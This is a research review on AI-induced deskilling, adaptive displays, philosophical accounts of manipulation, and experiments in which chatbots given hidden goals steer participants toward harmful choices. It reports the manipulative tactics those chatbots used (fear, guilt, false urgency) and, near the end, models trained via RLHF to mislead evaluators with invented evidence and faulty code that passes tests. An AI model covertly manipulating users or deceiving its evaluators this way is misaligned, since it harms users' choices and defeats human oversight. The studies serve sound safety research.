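Students in these studies were still learning, but the best-known evidence that AI might erode an established skill comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (reported in Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

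This was an observational study, and other things may have changed when the AI arrived. In a response published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382. Busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas anyway. Sánchez treats such before-and-after comparisons as a reason to investigate, not as proof of an effect.

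Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp they judged to be at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
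| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate, but the estimates are imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found. The less experienced doctors had been in the study for about two years on average by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

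Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the different results. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian study measured it once doctors no longer had the AI. Doctors may search less carefully while they are used to having help, then recover once the help stops. If so, the risk is greatest in clinics that have AI in some rooms but not in others.

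### Noticing when the AI is wrong

A person can check an AI's work only if they know what a mistake looks like. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 experienced programmers to complete two short tasks with a code library they had never used. Half could ask GPT-4o for help, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. In the paper, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, a slightly larger gap of 17 percentage points.

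The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask people to diagnose errors in code. Programmers without AI had encountered more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. Four people who repeatedly asked the AI to find or fix their errors averaged 24% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and Shen and Tamkin had not planned the comparison by question type.

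Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged some headlines alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new headlines alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But accuracy on the new headlines was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more fakes.

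People's accuracy at the start of each session, before any contact with the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. They therefore seem to have partly recovered between sessions, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest doctors may do. Rani and colleagues did not include a group without AI, so boredom or tiredness might explain some of the decline.

Neither study tested whether people became worse at catching an AI's mistakes after using it for a long time. Researchers could test this by giving people a mostly reliable AI for several weeks, then inserting errors and checking whether these people accept more of them than newcomers do. The experiments on over-reliance inserted errors, but within a single session.

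People can't always tell how much they have learned. Students with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as their classmates. In the board game, people who had received AI help rated their unaided success higher than people who had never had that help. The programmers were more realistic, since those with AI reported learning less.

### Forming one's own view of what matters

There is very little evidence on whether people who use AI stop working out their own priorities. Liu and colleagues present their results as a first step towards studying the loss of autonomous thought, but they measured whether people kept trying to solve problems with known answers, and someone who gives up on fractions may still know what they want from a pension.

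Noti and Chen's bail experiment is slightly more relevant, because constant advice changed even the estimates people made before seeing the algorithm's. But it concerned a question of fact and lasted only one session.

Most of the other evidence is self-reported. Trattner cites a survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI, and notes that this describes an experience but does not demonstrate a loss of skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* reports how clinicians perceived the risk of deskilling. The table shows which studies tested people without AI, and when.

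| Study | What people did without AI | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Mathematics exam | Same class session |
| Liu and colleagues | Three problems | Immediately |
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on the code library | Straight after the tasks |
| Rani and colleagues | Judged new headlines | Same session, and again two and four weeks after the first |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | Supervised placement test | After a period of practice |
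| Budzyń and colleagues | Colonoscopies | While using AI on other patients |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Colonoscopies | After removal of the AI |
| Lee and colleagues; the pulmonology survey | Nothing: they only gave opinions | – |

To study whether people lose their own priorities, researchers would need to ask participants what they cared about in a decision before showing any advice, and repeat this with new decisions over months. If AI users came to list fewer considerations, or only those the AI usually presented, and people without AI did not, that would be evidence of a loss.

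### When people see only the form they find easiest

None of these studies used a system that adapted its displays to each person, and such a system could add to the losses. Its designer will normally make it favour displays that lead to quick and accurate decisions. For a reader who struggles with percentages, it may learn to show every medical risk as counts of patients. The reader will understand those risks better, as the mammogram problem showed, but will never practise working with percentages, and so will be no better prepared when a hospital letter uses them to give a test's accuracy.

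Trattner summarises research on learning that supports this concern. Easier practice can improve performance at the time without producing the best long-term retention. "Desirable difficulties", such as recalling an answer instead of rereading it, feel harder but often help people remember. Once the system stops showing a reader percentages, it also gets no new evidence about how well the reader can use them, so it may still treat someone as weak with numbers years after they took a statistics course.

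Rani and colleagues' conversations may show the same conflict. When the chatbot asked more guiding questions, people tended to be better at spotting fakes before each session (a correlation of 0.46) but slightly worse during the conversation (−0.18). A system that selected for immediate accuracy would tend to drop those questions. However, this was an exploratory analysis of many conversational strategies, and people who were already good at the task may have led the chatbot to ask more questions.

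Helping people now and helping them learn do not always conflict. GPT Tutor produced better practice and exam scores than GPT Base. Seeing counts of patients might also teach readers how the percentages fit together. Researchers could check this by giving some people only their easiest format and others a mixture, then testing everyone later on the harder format. Buçinca and colleagues had little success training a system to maximise learning, so designers don't yet have a dependable method for choosing the mixture.

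### When a system learns from choices it has influenced

A system that adapts to people's preferences has to infer them, often from past choices. If the system's displays influenced those choices, the inferred preferences may reflect that influence rather than what the person prefers.

Suppose a savings assistant describes two plans, one safer and one with more growth, to a user who has no preference between them. The user chooses each plan half the time when the descriptions are even-handed, but chooses a plan 70% of the time when the assistant stresses its advantages.

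The assistant begins with ten even-handed descriptions, and by chance the user picks the safer plan six times. The assistant concludes that the user prefers safety and stresses it in the next 100 descriptions, and the user picks the safer plan about 70 times. That makes 76 safe choices out of 110, or 69%. An analyst who assumed that the descriptions had no influence would calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 78%, which excludes the true figure of 50%. If the user had picked the safer plan four times in the first ten instead of six, the same process would have led to 34 safe choices out of 110 and a profile of someone who likes growth. About three-quarters of users with no preference would get an uneven split in their first ten choices, which would lead the assistant to infer a preference they don't have.

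A weak preference can also grow. Suppose another user would choose the safer plan 55% of the time without any influence. After each round of choices, the assistant re-estimates the preference and adjusts its emphasis. For each percentage point the estimate is above 50%, the emphasis adds 0.8 points to the chance of a safe choice. The first estimate is 55%, so the chance rises to 55 + 0.8 × 5 = 59% in the next round and 55 + 0.8 × 9 = 62.2% in the one after. It eventually settles at 75%, because 55 + 0.8 × 25 = 75. Of the 25 points above 50%, 5 come from the user's original preference and 20 from the assistant's influence.

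In tasks with a correct answer, feedback of the kind Modiste used limits this problem, because the display can't change which answer is correct. Decisions that depend on a person's preferences have no such answer to check against, so every choice the assistant encourages looks like a success.

The assistant could measure the preference properly by sometimes giving an even-handed description at random and learning only from those choices. But 20 such choices would leave a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, and 100 would leave about 10. Few people choose a savings plan that often, so the assistant would have to estimate the average effect of its emphasis across many users and subtract it. That average would be wrong for anyone who is unusually easy or hard to influence. Neither method would work if the user had come to prefer safety after months of hearing about its advantages,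 because they would then choose it under an even-handed description too.

No published experiment on adaptive decision aids seems to have measured this feedback loop, so its size in real products is unknown.

### Which skills people can safely hand over

People have let tools replace many of their skills without much harm. Few adults do long division by hand, and calculators make most of them better at arithmetic in practice. Shen and Tamkin accept a version of this argument. They left code writing out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI tools improve. On this view, users don't need to be able to turn percentages into counts if a system always does it correctly.

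Calculators are safe to depend on partly because they are almost always right, whereas GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. Current models are much more accurate at school mathematics, which strengthens the argument for letting them do such work. But an AI that adapts its explanations to the reader must also be right about the reader, and the reader may have no easy way to check that.

The tool must also be available when people need it. A doctor who finds polyps only with software needs it in every examination room, and the doctors in Budzyń and colleagues' study did not have it in every room.

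Losing a skill is also a problem when people need it for something they still have to do themselves. Liu and colleagues make this point in reply to the calculator argument, saying that students who never master fractions will struggle with algebra. Similarly, if an organisation relies on a programmer to catch an AI's mistakes, the programmer needs to keep the ability to find errors in code. Experts who stop practising a skill may be able to recover it, unlike beginners who never learned it.

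A calculator works on the problem its user enters and gives everyone the same answer, whereas an adaptive assistant can suggest which problem to work on and learn to emphasise the results that a particular user tends to accept. Someone can let an assistant work out how much a limit on restaurant spending would save and lose nothing important. But if they also let it decide whether restaurant meals matter more to them than clothes, they have no separate answer to compare with its advice, and the assistant has only their past choices to learn from.

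## When tailoring becomes manipulation, and how it is measured

An assistant that has learned which arguments a user tends to accept can use them to persuade rationally, by offering reasons the user can inspect and reject, or to manipulate, by bypassing or impairing the user's reasoning. Philosophers mostly agree on the clear cases but draw the boundary in different places, and some adaptive displays are borderline. Researchers measuring manipulation by AI therefore have to decide what to count without a settled definition.

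### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. The weakness may be common to most people, such as sensitivity to framing, or particular to the individual, such as a specific fear or a shortage of money. For example, a psychiatrist who advertised only to people who seemed depressed, at the times of day when they seemed to feel worst, would be manipulating them, but a doctor who put contact details on a health website probably would not.

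*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that many familiar kinds of manipulation are not hidden. People usually notice guilt trips and peer pressure, and a parent knows what a teenager who nags for a phone is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the tactic and failed. Once people know about an influence, they can allow for it when they decide. This reply is less convincing for nagging, which the teenager does not try to hide.

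The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if the person dwells on something that matters less to the choice. The definition covers a guilt trip that makes someone feel guiltier than they should, whether or not they notice it. It doesn't obviously cover nagging, which can wear a person down without misleading them. In 2025 Noggle widened the definition to include inducing any mistake, such as giving in to pressure against one's better judgement.

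In *(Online) manipulation*, Michael Klenk argues that hiddenness can't define manipulation, because manipulation is sometimes open. On his view, people manipulate when they choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person they are influencing. He first called this carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word wrongly suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care, and he now calls it indifference. A system that selects whichever message works best can fit this description even if it has no intentions in the ordinary sense. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* mentions recommender systems and generative AI in this context.

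Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. Shlomo Cohen, for instance, treats it as a matter of degree that depends on features such as secrecy and the use of psychological weaknesses.

### Nudges and hypernudges

Every display has to use some wording and some order, and these affect what people choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use this fact to defend nudges, which are changes to the setting in which people choose that are meant to influence their choices, such as enrolling employees in a pension by default or putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. They argue that designers can't avoid influencing people, so designers might as well do it for people's benefit.

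The encyclopedia's answer is that some unintended influence may be unavoidable, but a designer who deliberately exploits a bias still needs a justification. The comparison is to a passenger on a crowded train, who can't avoid bumping into people but isn't entitled to push a rival job candidate out of the door. Susser and colleagues would ask whether a nudge is hidden and whether it corrects a weakness or exploits one. A nutrition label passes this test because it helps shoppers think about what they are buying. Susser and colleagues consider the cafeteria nudge plausibly manipulative, though its benefits might still justify it. By the same test, showing a mammogram result as counts of patients is like the label, because it makes the calculation easier.

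Sunstein has argued that manipulative nudges are sometimes justified, but in 2025 he proposed a legal right against some forms of manipulation, with an approximate definition that would be good enough for regulators.

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that uses data about each person and keeps changing as more data arrives. Everyone in a cafeteria sees the same shelves, so a customer or inspector can look at how the manager has arranged them. A hypernudge shows each person a different arrangement, which may have changed by the next visit. Susser and colleagues add that people stop paying attention to technology once they are used to it, which makes its influence even harder to notice. A savings assistant that re-estimates a user's preferences after every choice and adjusts its emphasis to match is a hypernudge, even if nobody designed it to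 exploit anyone.

### Applying the accounts to three displays

The accounts differ on whether three of the designs covered earlier are manipulative: a coarse score, an altered explanation that improves accuracy, and arguments fitted to a person's values. These conclusions are inferences from the definitions, and the philosophers did not state them.

| Display | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Indifference |
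|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse score, under a rule the officer knows | Not manipulation | Probably not | Depends on why the bank chose it |
| Altered explanation that improves accuracy | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Fitted arguments for a ranking assigned in advance | Only if a hidden aim is enough | Depends on whether the arguments mislead | Manipulation |

In Dreyfuss and Hoong's model, the bank announces how it turns scores into messages, so a loan officer who reads "above 50%" knows that a more precise figure exists. The bank influences the officer openly, to offset the officer's tendency to give the AI too little weight. If the bank let officers believe that the AI could produce nothing more precise, Susser and colleagues would have more reason to object.

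Noggle's account is harder to apply. An officer may guess that an applicant's score is 0.75 when it is really 0.6, and the bank could correct the guess but chooses not to. However, the guess is a reasonable one to make from a true statement, and in the earlier example it led to a final estimate closer to the AI's score than the exact figure did. Someone who judged each belief separately might call this manipulation, even though the officer's overall view of the applicant has improved.

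On Klenk's account, the bank's purpose matters. The bank is indifferent to its officers' reasoning if it wanted a certain number of approvals and would have used any message that produced them, but not if it chose the message because it helps officers respond to evidence they would otherwise discount.

Li and Yin's altered explanations are the clearest case. Participants could not find out that a program had selected the scores for their effect, and the scores exploited people's tendency to trust a number placed beside a fact. People came away with a false idea of how the AI had reached its answer. Apart from a loose condition on their sum, nothing in the program's search required the scores to reveal any reason for the AI's recommendation. Even the benign version is therefore manipulation under all three accounts, although it led to better decisions. Under Anne Barnhill's variant of Noggle's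 approach, however, manipulation typically works against the person's interests, so an alteration that helps them might not count.

Rahman and colleagues' stock-ranking chatbot was open about its evidence, and participants noticed the tailoring, but they did not know that the researchers had assigned its ranking. This counts as hidden influence only if concealing the aim is enough when the arguments are visible. Appealing to someone's wish for an investment that lasts also does not exploit a weakness. For Noggle, it matters whether the chatbot drew attention to something relevant, such as the person's age, or gave them the false impression that the ranking suited them especially well. The chatbot is most clearly manipulative on Klenk's account, because it would have connected the same personal facts to whichever ranking it had to defend.

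An adviser who picked a stock because the client wanted something that lasts could use exactly the same words as a manipulative adviser without manipulating anyone, so a researcher with only the transcript can't tell them apart.

### Process harm and outcome harm

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two harms from manipulation. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide for themselves, and the researchers hold that all manipulation causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation works and the resulting belief or action is against the person's interests. The altered explanations caused process harm while improving the average outcome. A person can also suffer a bad outcome without process harm, as when an adviser argues honestly for an investment that then fails.

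Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it benefits them, because it leaves them unable to understand their own choices. They imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all their life and one day finds it gone. This person would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause.

Others question whether manipulation always reduces autonomy, the ability to run one's own life. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision seems to support her autonomy, at least in the long run. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. On this view, researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy rather than assume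 it does.

Experiments on AI manipulation measure what the AI writes and what people choose, but not yet whether people reason less well. Regulators face a related choice about which harm to target, and the EU's AI Act concentrates on outcomes.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). They ran nine studies, one on each of three topics (public policy, finance and health) in each country.

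Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then gave their opinion again. About a third talked to an AI that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked to an AI that had a covert goal but no instructions to use those tactics, and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Conversations in both groups lasted at least five turns. Everyone else turned over static information cards, which also favoured one side.

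In the policy studies, people considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus (up to $3 in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could ask to see a financial adviser and stake what appeared to be a real $1 bonus on their chosen split. In the health studies, they compared two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. They could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements.

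They counted a belief as flipped if the person started out disagreeing with the AI or the cards and crossed the midpoint. For people who were neutral or already agreed, they counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who began at 60 would have to reach 80.

The results are odds ratios, which compare each AI with the cards. In finance, for example, the cards flipped the beliefs of 153 people and failed with 282, so the odds were 153/282, or 0.54. The AI with manipulative instructions flipped 327 and failed with 175, giving odds of 1.87. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean the AI did no better than the cards. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

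| Topic | Outcome | AI with goal and tactics | AI with goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthened belief | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) |
| Public policy | Flipped belief | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) |
| Public policy | Signed petition | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.25 (1.06 to 1.48) |
| Public policy | Donated money | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) |
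| Finance | Strengthened belief | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) |
| Finance | Flipped belief | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) |
| Finance | Asked for adviser | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) |
| Finance | Staked bonus | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) |
| Health | Strengthened belief | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| Health | Flipped belief | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) |
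| Health | Asked for adviser | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) | 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) |
| Health | Paid for trial supply | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) |

In policy and finance, the AI changed beliefs more than it changed behaviour. About 40% of people signed the petition after talking to the AI that had been given manipulative instructions, compared with 34% after the cards. In finance, 62% staked their bonus, compared with 52% after the cards. They staked it on a division they had chosen themselves, so the decision to stake it partly reflects how confident they felt.

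The AI had much less effect in health, where the version with only a goal strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Participants rated this version's knowledge there at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy, and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information supplied.

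The cards also explain part of the difference. The health cards imitated reviews from a focus group and strengthened the beliefs of 58% of the people eligible for that measure, compared with 47% for the policy cards and only 17% for the finance cards. The AI with manipulative instructions strengthened the beliefs of 59% in health, 56% in policy and 49% in finance. By this measure it strengthened beliefs most often in health, and the finance results look so large partly because the finance cards had so little effect. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the cards may have affected the comparison.

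The AI's advantage over the cards does not show that it manipulated people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations persuade more than written messages even without manipulative instructions, so an honest AI that announced its goal might also have done better than the cards, but the experiment did not include one. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. The belief changes are also only a rough stand-in for outcome harm, because neither side of the argument was clearly bad for participants, who lost nothing by preferring the steady fund or opposing facial recognition.

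Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US on almost every outcome. In policy and health, for instance, they were more likely to commit money but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings from one country may not apply in another. But these comparisons combined people who talked to the AI with people who saw the cards, so they don't show whether the AI's advantage over the cards also differs by country.

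### Counting manipulative tactics

To estimate process harm, the researchers counted how often the AI used eight "manipulative cues": appealing to fear, appealing to guilt, maligning another group, casting doubt on the person's sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, making false promises, creating false urgency, and pressing the person to conform. A language model checked every AI reply in the policy studies for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told the AI to use them and in 8.8% when the AI had only a covert goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning others were the most common.

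None of the real participants talked to an AI without a covert goal, but simulated conversations included this comparison. In those, an AI that was only supposed to help someone decide used a manipulative cue in 1.9% of replies, compared with 22.3% for an AI with a covert goal and 64.5% for one that also had manipulative instructions. A covert goal therefore seems to make these tactics more common even when nobody asks for them.

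These rates are approximate. The language model that did the counting agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but with ordinary human raters on only 57.3% of difficult cases. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the difficult cases agreed with the model more than with those raters, but their agreement with both was low.

Using more cues did not reliably make the AI more successful. In policy, the AI with manipulative instructions used them more than three times as often as the AI with only a goal, but their effects on beliefs and behaviour did not differ significantly. The manipulative instructions did strengthen more beliefs in finance, and both strengthened and flipped more beliefs in health, but the researchers did not count cues in those studies.

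The link to belief change varied by cue. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it cast doubt on their sources or maligned a group. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour. These are correlations, and the AI may have appealed to fear or guilt more often when a person was already resisting.

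The cue count also depends on a particular idea of manipulation. It fits Noggle's account fairly well, because most of the cues are meant to produce false beliefs or exaggerated emotions. It fits Klenk's less well, because on his account an AI can manipulate with a calm, accurate argument chosen purely for its effect, which may contain none of the cues. Almost everything the goal-only AI wrote served an aim that participants didn't know about, so the rate would be far above 8.8% if a hidden aim were enough for manipulation.

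### When one option is clearly worse

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, measured harmful outcomes more directly by making some options bad for the person choosing. They also compared manipulative AIs with a neutral AI rather than with cards.

Of the 233 participants, 116 worked through three financial scenarios and 117 through three emotional ones. In each scenario, they scored four options out of ten, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and scored the options again. One financial scenario was to choose a fitness tracker for someone with a stated budget and needs. Only one tracker suited that person. The others were a probable scam with few or no reviews, a model over budget, and a cheap one whose subscription would eventually cost too much. In the emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with a close friend,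 the good option was dealing with the problem constructively, and the harmful ones were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

The neutral AI had instructions to benefit the user. The manipulative AI had a hidden target. It earned 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the best one. A third version had the same target and a list of 11 manipulation strategies, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

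| Change in the person's favourite option | Neutral AI | Hidden target | Hidden target and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: beneficial shift | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: beneficial shift | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures for harmful shifts, 35.8% with the neutral AI and 62.3% with the hidden target.)

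Sabour and colleagues report effect sizes with Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two percentages. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. For harmful shifts, the gap between the neutral AI and each manipulative one was 0.64 to 0.68. For beneficial shifts, it was 0.73 to 0.77 in the financial scenarios and about 0.4 in the emotional ones.

A "harmful shift" includes moving from one bad option to another, which doesn't necessarily leave the person worse off. Counting everyone who ended up favouring the best option, whether they kept it or made a beneficial shift, avoids this problem. In the financial scenarios, people did so in about 48% of decisions with the neutral AI and 15% with the AI that had only a hidden target. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 66% and 37%.

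The list of strategies added almost nothing to the harmful shifts. Together with the DeepMind results, this suggests that a hidden goal can account for most of the effect and that the person who sets it needs no special knowledge of manipulation. But Sabour and colleagues didn't test an AI that openly promoted a bad option, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from hiding the goal and how much from arguing for only one side.

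Most participants did not seem to realise what was happening. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of people with the hidden-target AI found it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those with the neutral one. When they described their impressions of the hidden-target AI, 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, rising to 28.9% when the AI also had the strategies. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% mentioned any. These figures may understate people's suspicions, because the survey had no question about ulterior motives.

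The evidence about who is most vulnerable was weak. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts in the financial scenarios (p = 0.03), but self-esteem was one of nearly thirty factors tested, so the result could easily be due to chance.

### What artificial choices leave unknown

In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, nobody had to wear the fitness tracker or repair a real friendship, and the basic payment of about £8 did not depend on choosing well. People might be more careful with their own money. In Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiment, payment and feedback together roughly doubled the share of wrong AI answers that people rejected. Participants in the DeepMind studies could lose at most a few dollars of bonus money from the researchers. We can't infer from these experiments how easily an AI could persuade someone to give up their savings.

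Because the products were invented, participants lacked their usual defences. A shopper who doubts a chatbot can read independent reviews, ask a friend or stick with a familiar brand. Sabour and colleagues gave the products no names, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window, to stop them looking up the campaign groups. This probably made people easier to influence than they would be in a shop. The policies were real issues on which people may already have had opinions. That could explain why the AI's advantage over the cards was smaller for policy than for finance, but so could the weakness of the finance cards.

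Participants were paid and had to complete at least five or ten turns, whereas a real user who became suspicious could close the chat after one message. Sabour and colleagues also paid a bonus to the top 10% of participants, based partly on the quality of their dialogue, which gave people a reason to cooperate with the AI.

Other features of the experiments may have made manipulation look less dangerous than it is. For ethical reasons, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, some of whom might be especially easy to exploit. The conversations were short, while people may use a personal assistant for months and come to trust it. Neither team checked whether the changes lasted, so the effects might fade within days or grow with repeated contact.

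Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to test whether an AI can manipulate people. They could instead give an AI a hidden goal that is good for participants, such as getting them to compare prices before a purchase they were already planning, and see whether the AI changes what they do with their own money. Participants would still need a full explanation afterwards. An AI may also be better at steering people towards sensible choices than towards harmful ones.

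Neither experiment shows how much tailoring adds to manipulation. Sabour and colleagues gave all three of their AIs the participant's scores on a short personality test, so they had no untailored AI for comparison. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised manipulation to future work. A direct test would need four groups, varying whether the AI has information about the person and whether it serves their interests or pursues a hidden target. If personal information improved choices when the AI served the person's interests and worsened them when it pursued a hidden target, researchers could compare the size of the benefit with that of the harm.

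## What the system is trained to achieve

An assistant that knows someone's circumstances can use them to help that person or to exploit them, depending on its objective. In either case, it can use a behaviour model to pick the display with the highest expected value:

expected value of display e = sum over all decisions d of P(d | x, e) × v(d)

Here P(d | x, e) is the predicted chance of decision d, x is the case and whatever the system knows about the person, and v(d) is the value of the decision to whoever set the objective. In Li and Yin's experiments, v was 1 for the target decision and 0 for any other. Changing the target was enough to make a helpful system harmful.

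### One customer, three displays

Suppose a savings app helps a customer choose between two funds that hold the same shares. On an investment of $10,000, fund A charges $20 a year and fund B charges $100, so A is the better choice. The app's owner earns a $10 commission if the customer picks A and $60 if they pick B. The customer leans towards B because a friend owns it.

The app can show a table of fees, a reply that praises the customer's thinking before describing both funds, or a pitch that links fund B to the customer's plan to buy a home and leaves out the fees. The predictions below are invented. They include the chance of a thumbs-up, because giving a rating is also a decision.

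| Display | Chooses fund A | Gives a thumbs-up | Expected commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of fees | 85% | 60% | $17.50 |
| Praise, then both funds | 45% | 85% | $37.50 |
| Pitch for fund B | 20% | 75% | $50.00 |

For example, the expected commission with the table of fees is 0.85 × $10 + 0.15 × $60 = $17.50. An app that maximises accuracy shows the table, one that maximises approval shows the praise, and one that maximises commission shows the pitch. All three apps have the same information about the customer and use the same behaviour model.

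The owner might try to balance commission against accuracy by adding w dollars to the score for each correct choice. A small change in w can then move the app from the worst display for the customer to the best, with no compromise in between. The pitch scores highest, at $58, when w is $40, but the table of fees scores highest, at $68.50, when w is $60. The switch comes at $50, which is the commission the owner gives up when a customer chooses A instead of B.

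Even a system trained to make people's decisions more accurate can still mislead them. Li and Yin's benign explanations improved decisions but gave people a false idea of how the AI worked.

### Accuracy requires a known answer

A developer has to know which decisions were right to train a system for accuracy. This is easy to tell for the two funds, which differ only in their fees. Researchers can also tell for old loans and bail cases because the outcomes were recorded.

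In ordinary use, the right answer may become known late or never. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Someone who picks a pension plan at 30 will wait decades for the result, and a sensible choice may still turn out badly through bad luck. If fund B were both safer and more expensive than fund A, the decision would be preference-sensitive, and the app could not fill in the accuracy column without knowing the customer's attitude to risk.

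Ratings and sales arrive within minutes, for every kind of decision. A developer who can't measure accuracy may therefore use one of them instead.

### Training on approval

Developers already train chatbots to write replies that people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to write replies that the second one scores highly. This training makes replies more correct only to the extent that people can recognise a correct reply.

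Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to check each answer or ten minutes to check each program.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
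|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions; judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, so it mainly increased evaluators' over-reliance on them. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

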